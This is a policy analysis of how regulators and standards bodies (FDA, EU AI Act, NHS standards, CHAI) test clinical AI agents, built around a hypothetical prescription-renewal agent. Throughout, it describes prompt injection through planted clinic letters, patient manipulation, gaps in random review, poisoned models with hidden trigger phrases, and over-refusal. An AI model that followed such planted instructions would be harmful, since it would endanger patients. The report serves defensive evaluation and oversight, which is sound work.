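| The pharmacy never receives an order | Software compares the agent's log with the pharmacy's confirmations | Yes, within hours |
| A new version of the foundation model ignores warning signs | The manufacturer reruns a fixed set of tests every night | Usually, if the tests include those signs |
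| The agent renews a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding | A clinician finds the case in a random sample | Rarely, because bleeding can kill within days |
| A patient's kidneys fail a few months after a normal test | The next blood test, or a hospital admission | Only if somebody orders the test early |
| A patient manipulates the agent | A clinician notices something odd in the conversation | Rarely, because most conversations fall outside the sample |
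| A patient gives up after a needless refusal | Staff contact people who didn't complete their requests | Only if staff do this routinely |

Random review catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose a software update causes the agent to make an unsafe renewal in 1 case in 50. At about 3,300 renewals a month, clinicians who review 10% of all cases would almost certainly find the fault within a month, but by then it would have affected about 67 patients.

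If the rate is 1 in 2,000, the agent makes 20 unsafe renewals a year and the reviewers see two of them on average, with a 12% chance of seeing none all year. If they review only 5% of cases, as Utah's agreement permits in the last phase, the chance of seeing none rises to 36%. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every unsafe renewal they see.

Reviewing physicians often could not catch the AI's errors if they had only the AI's information. In Utah, the physicians judged renewals on what the AI had gathered. The office says that the drug list excludes medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, which both require blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, note that nothing public shows that the system can see laboratory results, and that "rules cannot escalate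 on data the system does not see." A reviewer with the same information would approve the same renewal, and the pilot would record it as agreement.

Scheduled checks are better suited to slow harms. In May, the Utah office proposed that patients on three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding should first get only a 30-day supply, then see a physician at about day 90 for a review that includes kidney function. Every such patient would get the check, so catching a problem would not depend on a reviewer picking the right case. The office also proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts.

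For sudden harms, either the evidence has to come before release or a clinician has to keep approving the agent's decisions. The hospital could let its agent renew cholesterol drugs alone after a clean period in shadow mode, while clinicians continue to approve every blood thinner renewal. The hospital would also need someone with the authority to switch the agent off the same day. Utah's office can end its agreement at any time, but Doctronic's regular reports arrive monthly, so a fault could continue for weeks before officials learned of it, unless the company or a patient told them sooner.

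## What do regulators require now, and what are they considering?

Current laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require makers of medical software to control risks and secure their products. None of the laws described here mentions prompt injection or sets a pass mark for resisting it. FDA came closest in its nonbinding discussion paper of August 2026.

The maker of the renewal agent has to distinguish binding rules from everything else that regulators publish. In a draft guidance that Innolitics reprints, FDA says its guidance documents describe its current thinking and generally create no enforceable duties. A manufacturer may depart from guidance but should expect a reviewer to ask why. A discussion paper has even less force, because the agency has not yet taken a position.

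### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and it doesn't work mainly through chemical action, as a drug does. Software can meet this definition without any hardware. FDA, as quoted by Innolitics, says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

Congress has excluded some kinds of software, including programs for billing and scheduling and most electronic health records. It also excluded decision support that meets four conditions:

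- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA can reverse this policy without going to Congress.

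The renewal agent fails the third and fourth conditions because it sends prescriptions itself, most of them without a clinician's review, so it is probably a device. A version that only drafts renewals for a clinician to approve, and shows the kidney test each one is based on, might meet all four conditions and need no FDA review.

That boundary relies heavily on the clinician. As the dermatology experiment showed, physicians can give up a correct answer when the AI disagrees. The legal test is whether a professional can check the recommendation, and a manufacturer could meet it without measuring how often professionals actually check.

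One agent can also do work both inside and outside FDA's authority. Hall Render, a law firm, notes that care coordination, documentation and patient outreach may fall outside it, while an agent that takes clinically significant action may fall within it. The renewal agent does both kinds of work. Covington points out that the August paper doesn't specify which generative AI functions are devices, a question many developers need answered first.

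### Security duties for connected devices

Since March 2023, US law has set security requirements for any medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. If the renewal agent is a medical device, it would meet all three criteria. Its maker would then have to give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release and a list of the product's software components. The maker would also have to maintain processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" and supply updates and patches.

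FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends threat modelling, in which the manufacturer maps how data moves through the product, identifies where an attacker could interfere and records a defence for each point. For the renewal agent, one entry might describe a letter from an outside clinic containing an instruction that leads the agent to renew a blood thinner. The recorded defence might be that the software sends every such case to a clinician, and the manufacturer would then test whether it does.

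For security testing, the same guidance recommends trying malformed and unexpected inputs, looking for known vulnerabilities and attempting to break in (penetration testing). FDA also wants to know how independent and skilled the testers were, what they covered and how long they worked.

This wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, but a manufacturer could follow it and still miss that vulnerability. A penetration tester who can't get into the agent's server might report that the product is secure. But the impatient patient from the earlier examples doesn't need to get into the server, because the hospital lets every patient send messages. A hospital can learn from the component list that the product contains faulty code, but not that its foundation model follows instructions hidden in a letter.

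A separate FDA draft from January 2025 deals with AI more directly. Its cybersecurity section lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model err. The draft covers validation in a different section, so the maker of the renewal agent could easily assign validation and cybersecurity to different teams. Someone would still have to check whether an attack changes a clinical decision.

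### What FDA cleared in UpDoc

FDA has already authorised one product in which patients talk to a language model about their treatment. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The company applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance 85 days later, on 23 December, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc announced the clearance only in June 2026, describing the product as the first of its kind to use patient-facing large language models.

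The language model's role is narrow. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* describes two separate services behind the patient's app. A conversation service talks to the patient and collects information. A clinical service works out the insulin instructions from settings chosen by a health professional, including the dosing algorithm, glucose targets and safety rules. The consultancy interprets the clearance as covering a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, not anything like an autonomous doctor.

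In this invented example, a clinician sets a rule that adds two units of insulin when the average of three morning glucose readings is above 130. A patient reports 118, 125 and 122. The average is about 122, so the dose stays the same. The patient cannot change the rule through conversation, however persuasive they are. But if the model records 118 as 180, the software correctly calculates an average of 142 from the wrong readings and adds two units. The most important test of such a product is whether the right numbers reach the algorithm, including when a patient corrects an earlier answer or gives readings from two different days.

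FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and often takes no new clinical trial. FDA classed UpDoc as a drug dose calculator, a category that does not indicate that the product contains a language model. Innolitics' *K253281 · Updoc, Inc. · NDC · Dec 23, 2025 · Anesthesiology* shows that the regulation covering that product type was written for calculators that predict normal lung function.

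According to that record, UpDoc complied with IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, with FDA's cybersecurity guidance and with standards for testing whether people can use a device safely. None of these documents sets a maximum attack success rate. The software had a "major" level of concern, FDA's older term for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. FDA also cleared a plan that lets UpDoc make certain later changes to the product without a new application.

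This precedent is of little use to the renewal agent as currently designed, because the agent's foundation model decides whether to renew, whereas UpDoc's fixed algorithm decides the dose. The manufacturer could redesign the agent so that the model collects facts and ordinary code applies the renewal rules. The agent would be less able to interpret an unusual clinic letter, but an attacker would have far fewer decisions to influence.

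### The status of the August 2026 paper

FDA published the paper, which contains 26 questions, on 18 August and accepted public comments until 19 October. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no policy changes and doesn't convey what evidence the agency expects in applications. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

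The paper could still matter a great deal, because a spokesperson for FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that it would inform future guidance. That guidance may take years. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on an earlier generation of AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance documents later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy one product at a time, and it approved the first plans for future device changes in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. Manufacturers will probably learn as much from the next few clearances like UpDoc's as from the paper.

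### Two ways of measuring risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid. One axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The other is how independently the function acts, on four levels. The function may give information without pointing to an action, as a heart-disease risk score does; direct someone towards an action; act under a clinician's supervision; or act alone.

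The table shows FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them.

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts alone | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A function that only gives advice can therefore be high-risk, and an autonomous one isn't necessarily in the highest-risk category. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, compares the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971, because a mistake is more likely to cause harm when the product acts with less oversight.

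FDA would judge an output by its substance. According to Hall Render, advice can direct a patient even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. The same answer may also be riskier for a patient than for a specialist, who is better able to notice an error. A long conversation can move from general information to instruction, so FDA is considering how to assess realistic conversations as a whole.

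The renewal agent acts alone, which determines its position on the first axis. Its position on the second depends on the drug, because wrongly renewing a cholesterol tablet will seldom do serious harm, while wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill. If the manufacturer rated the whole agent by its typical drug, it would understate the risk to the patients who most need protection. Rating each drug group separately would fit FDA's focus on functions.

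Neither axis records how easily outsiders can send input to the product. One renewal agent might read only the hospital's own laboratory results, while another might read letters from any clinic. Both act alone and could renew the wrong drug, so they would fall in the same square of the grid, but the second needs much more testing for resistance to manipulation.

### The ten proposed benchmarking elements

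FDA's approach to evaluation before release has two parts. The first is benchmarking, meaning large-scale testing without patients. The second is confirmation under clinical conditions, by one or more of the five methods described in the previous section. The agency doesn't expect anyone to test every possible input. It wrote that doing so "may be unreasonable", in a passage that DHInsights quotes, and it compares the problem to examining a medical student.

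Testers would examine the finished product as configured for real use. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that a foundation model's own scores are unlikely to be enough.

The table lists the ten elements, using the summary by Innolitics. The tests in the last column are invented.

| Element | What FDA would look for | A possible test of the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Slow escalation, too much reassurance, too many or too few escalations | A patient on a blood thinner mentions bruises, then black stools |
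| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Effects of prompt injection, other adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations; over-refusal | A letter contains a planted instruction, and an ordinary request must still go through |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | Two guidelines set different intervals for a blood test |
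| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, interactions, special groups of patients | A new pregnancy makes a long-standing drug unsafe |
| Information gathering and analysis | Missing questions, incomplete lists of diagnoses, conclusions reached too early | The newest kidney test is on the second page of results |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | A filtration rate appears as 280 instead of 28 |
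| Communication and comprehension | Clarity, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | A patient doesn't know what "anticoagulant" means |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Changes between repeated runs, wordings and orders of input | The same record goes in 20 times with its documents shuffled |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent or literacy | Patients describe the same symptom in different dialects |
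| Agentic competencies | Safe planning, recognition of tool errors, human checks before irreversible steps | The pharmacy connection fails after the agent sends an order |

The last element applies only to agents. From the others, the manufacturer would choose those that fit the product's intended use and risk, and would set its methods and pass marks in advance.

The second element matters most for resistance to manipulation. It would also count over-refusal as a failure, so a manufacturer couldn't pass with an agent that refuses nearly everything.

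But the element is about staying within scope, and the most worrying attacks on the renewal agent don't take it out of scope. A letter that causes it to renew metformin for a patient with failing kidneys makes it do its normal job badly. An attack might also suppress an escalation, falsify a number or exploit a tool error, which all belong to different elements. A manufacturer that ran injection tests only for scope could pass all ten elements and still have a dangerous weakness. It would be safer to run a selection of attacks against every element where a failure could cause severe harm.

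The amount of testing required is also unsettled. Ten copied attacks and a month of work by an adaptive red team could both count as testing for prompt injection.

### What the commenters objected to

RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments with varied advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health-care providers and device companies among the commenters.

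One of the most detailed objections came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea of two axes but argues that neither manufacturers nor FDA reviewers have a consistent basis for placing a product on them. The Chamber agrees that a disclaimer doesn't make advice less directive, but it wants a test for what does make advice directive, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

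This objection is strong. If an agent fills in a renewal and waits for a clinician to click "approve", one company could call this advice, since nothing happens without the click, while another could call it supervised action, since the agent has prepared the whole order. Both descriptions are reasonable, but under a scheme that ties the required evidence to the grid, the first company might have to do less testing for an identical product.

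The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also fears sudden jumps in FDA's requirements between categories, because companies might design products to stay just inside a category instead of making them safer. It wants FDA to use the grid to plan evidence, not as a new system of legal classes. That would suit its members, who would keep their existing routes to market, but the worry about boundaries is fair. Covington finds no clear link between the grid and the three existing US device classes.

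The lobby is less convincing when it asks FDA not to presume that products for patients carry more risk. Patients are usually less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, which is a good reason to start from a higher risk rating and let the manufacturer argue for a lower one. The lobby rightly distinguishes a tool that prepares information for a future appointment from one that recommends an immediate change of medicine, but the second axis can already capture that difference.

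The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's other main objection is to the word "competency". FDA's approach borrows from how doctors train and qualify, but the Chamber thinks a broad claim of competence would imply that a system has abilities like a human's. It would prefer tests of defined tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate, with reports of where the system is reliable and where it isn't.

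Benchmark evidence supports this. An examiner who passes a junior doctor can assume many abilities that the exam didn't cover, because people who can reason about kidney failure can nearly always read the second page of a list, but the examiner can't assume the same of an agent. A certificate of "competence" based on final diagnoses would have hidden how poorly the 21 models described earlier listed alternative diagnoses.

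Still, the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. FDA's ten elements already divide the work into narrower abilities, and the agency ties them to the intended use. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, and doubts that the new names help. The maker of the renewal agent could run the same tests under either label, as long as its public claims describe the tests and not a general level of skill.

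Responsibility was another point of dispute. Provider groups told FDA that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because they are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The provider groups have a financial interest in that position, but developers are better placed to produce most of the evidence, because a hospital can't inspect a foundation model or run thousands of adversarial tests on every product it buys. The hospital is better placed to check how the product works with its own systems.

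Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt FDA has any authority over the most autonomous products, which can perform a doctor's duties. U.S. states license doctors, and FDA regulates products. An agent that renews prescriptions on its own looks like both a product and a practitioner, which helps explain why Utah could start its pilot through a state office.

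### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates clinical AI through two overlapping laws. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer must develop the software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management and information security. It must also set minimum IT security requirements, including protection against unauthorised access.

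The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk AI systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The renewal agent would almost certainly qualify. The notified body is meant to check the AI requirements during its ordinary assessment, and the manufacturer is meant to keep one set of technical documents for both laws.

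Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A missing page of kidney results would be an example.

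Article 15 is more specific about attacks than the American law. Systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits the last description, although the Act doesn't use the term.

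The phrase "unauthorised third parties" clearly covers an outside attacker who hides text in a letter. But a manufacturer might argue that this part of the duty doesn't cover a patient who manipulates the agent through their own account, because the patient is an authorised user. That argument would probably fail, because the wording about inputs designed to cause mistakes isn't limited to unauthorised third parties. A clinical standard could still remove the doubt by naming patients as possible attackers.

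Article 15 requires resilience but doesn't specify how a manufacturer should test for it, how many attacks a tester should attempt or what share may succeed. European standards bodies are supposed to supply these details. The article on human oversight requires manufacturers to design systems so that the people supervising them can stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

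The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but not of products like the renewal agent. Since August 2025, companies that supply these models have had to conduct and document such testing to find and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to society. The supplier of the renewal agent's foundation model may well have this duty. But it could test whether the model helps people build weapons and never run a test involving a prescription, so the agent's maker would learn little from the results about planted clinic letters.

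Under the Act as adopted, Article 15 starts to apply to AI in medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. So manufacturers do not yet have to meet Article 15 for medical devices.

A month later, the Commission proposed a bigger change as part of a plan to simplify device law. The proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, don't apply directly. The Commission could then write similar requirements into device law. Manufacturers have complained about duplicate rules, and a single set would be easier to follow. But patients would lose the protection of the Act's explicit requirement that these systems resist attacks, unless the Commission added it to device law.

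### The United Kingdom

England has two NHS safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software. Health bodies must "have regard to" both. The standards can apply to software that isn't a medical device, so an agent that only handles paperwork isn't automatically exempt.

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The manufacturer logs each hazard, along with its estimated likelihood and severity and the steps taken to control it. Before release, the manufacturer sets out its safety argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do much the same for its own setting, with its own safety officer and hazard log.

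For the renewal agent, one entry in the manufacturer's log might be "agent renews metformin despite a recent abnormal kidney test". The entry could list causes such as a second page of results that the agent never opened or a false statement in an outside letter. The control might be code that fetches the newest result, and the evidence would be a test of that code. The hospital would then add a cause that only it knows about, the overnight delay in its laboratory results.

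This structure suits manipulation well, since an attack is another cause of a hazard. But the standards contain no instruction to look for attacks or carry out adversarial tests, so a safety officer could complete every required document without mentioning prompt injection. NHS buyers have separately asked suppliers for evidence of a recent penetration test, which has the same limits as in the United States.

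The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices across the UK, and its AI work is still mostly exploratory. It runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how well existing rules work for new products. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on products that use large language models. A device's approval depends on its intended purpose, but these products may have capabilities that nobody has validated, and frequent updates make it hard to know what a product can safely do at any given time.

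The renewal agent has this problem. Its maker may have tested it only on renewals, but a patient can ask whether chest pain is a side effect, and the underlying foundation model will produce an answer. The manufacturer could block the question, pass it to a clinician or validate the answer. Each choice needs its own test, and a test set of only renewal requests would miss the problem. FDA's proposed element on scope deals with this gap.

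In 2025 the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care. Neither the commission nor the Airlock creates duties for manufacturers.

### Which rules require adversarial testing

The table separates duties to achieve a result, such as security, from duties to run a particular test. "Binding" means the rule applies today to the renewal agent's maker or its supplier, assuming the agent is a medical device.

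| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 | Relevant words | Adversarial testing of the clinical product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on connected devices | Binding | "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure" | Not named |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendation | Threat modelling, vulnerability testing and penetration testing | Recommended, without naming prompt injection |
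| FDA discussion paper | Under discussion | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection and over-refusal | Would be part of benchmarking |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | "protection against unauthorised access" | Not named |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Resilience against attempts to alter "use, outputs or performance" | Resilience required, no test named |
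| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Binding on the model's supplier | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" | No, only of the foundation model |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 in England | Health bodies must have regard to them | Identify, estimate and control clinical risks | Not named |
| MHRA AI Airlock | Exploratory | Capabilities beyond the validated scope | No |

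## Who should do the testing, and what do voluntary standards ask?

No law prescribes a test of clinical agents' resistance to manipulation, so manufacturers and hospitals have to look to voluntary guidance. Industry groups have been publishing it because federal regulation is missing, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). One of the most detailed frameworks for agents, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), lists prompt injection as a risk but contains no measure of it.

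### CHAI's first checklist

CHAI's early steering committee included Google, Microsoft, the health services company Optum, Mayo Clinic and several universities, with the FDA and other federal agencies as observers, according to CHAI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI* (2024).

In June 2024 the coalition turned its principles into yes/no questions. CHAI's *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) has four checkpoints: after planning, before a pilot, before full deployment, and at intervals afterwards. A "reporter" collects the evidence, and a "reviewer" decides whether it meets each criterion. The reviewer can work for the same organisation as the reporter, because CHAI considers outside review ideal but doesn't require it.

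The checkpoint before full deployment has 50 criteria. Some would be useful for the renewal agent, such as whether the team can measure automation bias and whether an independent third party could audit the plan. On security, CHAI asks whether someone has interviewed staff about possible risks, whether the organisation reviews its logs and whether it has an incident plan. None of the criteria involves attacking the system to test it. The hospital could answer yes to all the security questions without discovering that its agent follows instructions in a planted letter.

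CHAI chose the criteria largely by survey, keeping those that at least half the respondents rated "extremely important". A survey can show what people in the field agree on, but it tends to leave out risks that few of them have encountered yet.

### From yes/no questions to measurements

CHAI (2026) released its testing framework for agents and a best practice guide on 29 July. The framework sorts its metrics into four groups: usefulness, fairness, safety and reliability, and business. Most entries define something to count and give published results for comparison, which is an improvement on asking whether a team has "assessed" a risk.

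The table shows some of the safety metrics, with invented applications to the renewal agent.

| Metric | What it could count | What CHAI offers for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violations | Metformin renewals without a kidney test | 0.0% to 62.8% across 12 models in a general test |
| Errors of omission | Warning signs that the agent fails to flag | No benchmark |
| Automation bias | Planted errors that clinicians accept | No benchmark |
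| Output violations | Messages that reveal private information | 39% of cases for GPT-4 in a privacy test |
| Degradation under noise | Extra mistakes when a tool returns messy results | No threshold |

CHAI is right to include errors of omission and automation bias, because a test of the agent's actions alone would miss both. It assigns automation bias to the period after deployment, but a simulation with planted errors could measure it earlier. CHAI also mentions red-teaming before deployment in its entry on output violations, but doesn't specify how skilled the attackers should be, how long they should work or whether they should adapt.

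CHAI acknowledges that the evidence is thin. For example, it notes that the study behind its metric for abandoned phone calls doesn't measure them, and that it couldn't verify the sources for two other metrics. The framework also states that "no accepted gold standard for agent evaluation exists".

### Thirty-two gaps

CHAI has also arranged its metrics in a grid, with six risk domains as rows and six kinds of action as columns: calling tools, operating a screen, writing and running code, interpreting health data, passing information on, and carrying out whole tasks. Where a metric is missing, CHAI marks the gap and names what should fill it.

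| Risk domain | Gaps | One of the missing measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 7 | Whether an agent stays within its permitted access to records |
| Liability and irreversible actions | 2 | How often information disappears unnoticed when an agent passes it on |
| Prompt injection | 6 | How often text in a clinical input takes over a workflow |
| Malicious use | 6 | How well an agent resists attempts to misdirect its task |
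| Third parties and supply chain | 5 | Whether an agent verifies where outside data came from |
| Agent-to-agent interaction | 6 | Whether information survives a handover between agents |

The framework has a gap for prompt injection under every kind of action. The only metric in that row is degradation under noise, which is a poor substitute because an agent that handles garbled laboratory results well may still follow a clearly written instruction in a letter. The framework therefore tells manufacturers that they ought to measure injection, but they will have to find the method elsewhere. Researchers already report attack success rates for medical agents, so CHAI could probably fill some of these gaps soon.

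A version of the grid with ten risk domains adds patient safety, the agent's degree of autonomy, data and technology, and financial harm. CHAI labels each domain by whether it needs controls before agents run, while they run, or both. It labels prompt injection as needing controls only while agents run. Monitoring alone would rarely catch a manipulated renewal in time, and a manufacturer could take the label as permission to leave prompt injection until after release. The "both" label, which CHAI gives to patient safety, would be better.

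### What reference points leave undecided

CHAI's benchmark values are only reference points, so organisations have to set their own failure thresholds from a local baseline. This makes sense because a failure rate that is tolerable for booking appointments may be unacceptable for tasks involving blood thinners. But it also leaves each organisation to decide how many cases to test and what to do after a bad result.

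A local baseline also sets a lower standard where clinicians make more errors. If clinicians make unsafe renewals in 0.5% of cases at one hospital and 2% at another, an agent with a 1% rate would fail at the first and pass at the second. Patients at the second hospital might still be safer with the agent than with the clinicians, but passing the test wouldn't show that 1% was safe enough. Hospitals usually have no baseline for attacks, because they don't record how often clinicians are fooled by planted letters.

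The framework suggests a few numerical limits, including one for unequal treatment of patient groups and a maximum cost of $0.228 per successful task in settings comparable to the study that figure comes from. It suggests no numerical limit for severe harm under attack.

Some of the best practice guide's advice is easier to check. It says that an identified person should approve an agent's output before it enters the health record, and that voice agents should always escalate clinical warning signs. The renewal agent would break the first rule every time it wrote a note by itself. The guide also cautions that many workflows don't need an agent and would work better with fixed, validated software.

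Guidance only helps if people apply it. Low-code tools let staff build software with little programming. One health system in CHAI's group found about three times as many agents built with approved low-code tools as uses that had passed formal review.

### Accreditation and international standards

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI with CHAI in 2025. OR Manager (2025) lists the guidance's core recommendations: set up a governance committee with members from several disciplines, validate a model on local patients and workflows before using it, and keep monitoring it. None of these is an adversarial test. Local validation could show that the renewal agent misreads the hospital's laboratory codes, but, like a benchmark, it can't show how the agent responds to attacks if the test cases contain none.

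Many hospitals would struggle to do even this much. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy standard products and trust the vendor. In research it cites, 61% of hospitals using AI had validated its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias with their own data.

A hospital can manage a simple test. Two clinicians who each review 299 renewal decisions, at five minutes per decision, would need about 50 hours in total. A small hospital with 100 requests a month would need three months to collect the cases. A red team is much harder to find, and a rural hospital is unlikely to employ one.

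The international standard ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that the maker of the renewal agent has a process for handling risks, but it doesn't establish that this version of the agent withstood a particular kind of attack.

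### Four possible testers

Four kinds of organisation could do the testing, and each lacks something that another has.

| | Access | Skill | Cost | Independence | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Full access to its own software, little to the foundation model | Knows the product best, but may lack skilled attackers | Lowest per test | Lowest | Little |
| Deploying organisation | The finished product and real records | Clinical knowledge, often no red team | High if every hospital repeats every test | Moderate, since it may already have committed to the purchase | Best |
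| Independent laboratory | Whatever the contract allows | Can employ both clinicians and attackers | A fee that many buyers could share | Depends on its owners and customers | Little, unless hospitals supply cases |
| Public body | Whatever law or agreement provides | High in a few institutes, scarce elsewhere | Taxpayers' money or industry fees | High, though open to political pressure | Little at national level |

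Cost is a strong argument for doing the attack tests centrally. The earlier red-team example needed 59 independent testers. If each of them worked for two days at $1,500 a day, the test would cost $177,000. If 200 hospitals each commissioned their own test, together they would spend $35.4 million, mostly on finding the same weaknesses.

But a central tester would not know that one hospital's laboratory results arrive overnight, or that another stores outside letters in a field the agent doesn't read. The economist Alon Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. He says a sepsis prediction model from the health-record company Epic shows that a vendor's good results may not carry over to a hospital's own patients.

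Public bodies can do difficult security testing, as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute showed in their agent-hijacking experiment, though on office tasks. State programmes like Utah's could also do testing. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, considers the lack of proof that health AI tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) discusses with him how state programmes could help. Utah's experience suggests that they will help only if the state decides beforehand what to measure and has someone other than the company measure it.

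Testing should probably be divided among the manufacturer, an outside team and the hospitals. The manufacturer should run the full set of tests first, because it can fix the problems it finds. An outside team should then repeat the attack tests, and each hospital should test the agent with its own systems and records. Independence matters most for the attack tests, because their results depend on how hard the testers try. A manufacturer's own team has a reason to stop after two weeks without a successful attack, and readers of its report could not tell whether a third week would have exposed a failure.

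### The dispute over assurance laboratories

A health AI assurance laboratory would test products on behalf of many hospitals. Without one, a hospital with 80 beds often has no realistic option but to rely on the vendor's claims. Medical Economics' *How do we regulate AI purposefully* suggests public-private laboratories as one answer to dataset shift, where a system is used on patients unlike those in its development data. *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) gives outside organisations a broader role, including local governance and producing evidence.

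The main objection is conflict of interest. Many of the people with the necessary data and skills work for technology companies or for large academic hospitals that develop AI themselves. CHAI shows how hard it is to separate developers from the people who write the tests. Google and Microsoft sat on its early steering committee, and eight of the nine organisations that led its work on agents are companies (the exception is Duke). A company that helps to write a test could favour a version that its own product would pass or that smaller rivals couldn't afford. A laboratory that depends on manufacturers' fees might also lose customers if it failed too many products.

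Defenders can reply that a test written without developers would miss problems only developers have seen. CHAI's group also included clinicians and hospital staff, and the coalition published the framework on the code-sharing site GitHub, where critics can examine every metric. A laboratory could disclose its funding, refuse to test its owners' products and take its fees from a common pool, so that no manufacturer chooses its own tester.

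This reply is convincing for writing metrics, because anyone can read a published metric and object to it. It is weaker for judging products. A red-team report usually has to stay partly confidential because it describes attacks that still work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the testers were lenient.

An accreditor could check the laboratories by sending each one the same agent with a known weakness. If seven out of ten found it, hospitals would have reason to doubt the other three, which might lack skill or be reluctant to find fault. The accreditor would need a new weakness each time, since laboratories would soon learn to look for the old one.

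### Testing a model that belongs to somebody else

Whoever tests the renewal agent can send it any message or letter, but usually can't inspect the foundation model it runs on. Penn LDI describes products that combine one company's foundation model, another's fine-tuning and a third party's plug-ins, "with no clear regulatory accountability".

A tester can check for most attacks without inspecting the model, because the likeliest attackers, such as a patient or an outside clinic, can't inspect it either and also work only through messages and documents. But ordinary inputs don't reveal some faults, such as a poisoned model's response to a chosen phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could send thousands of messages without finding the fault.

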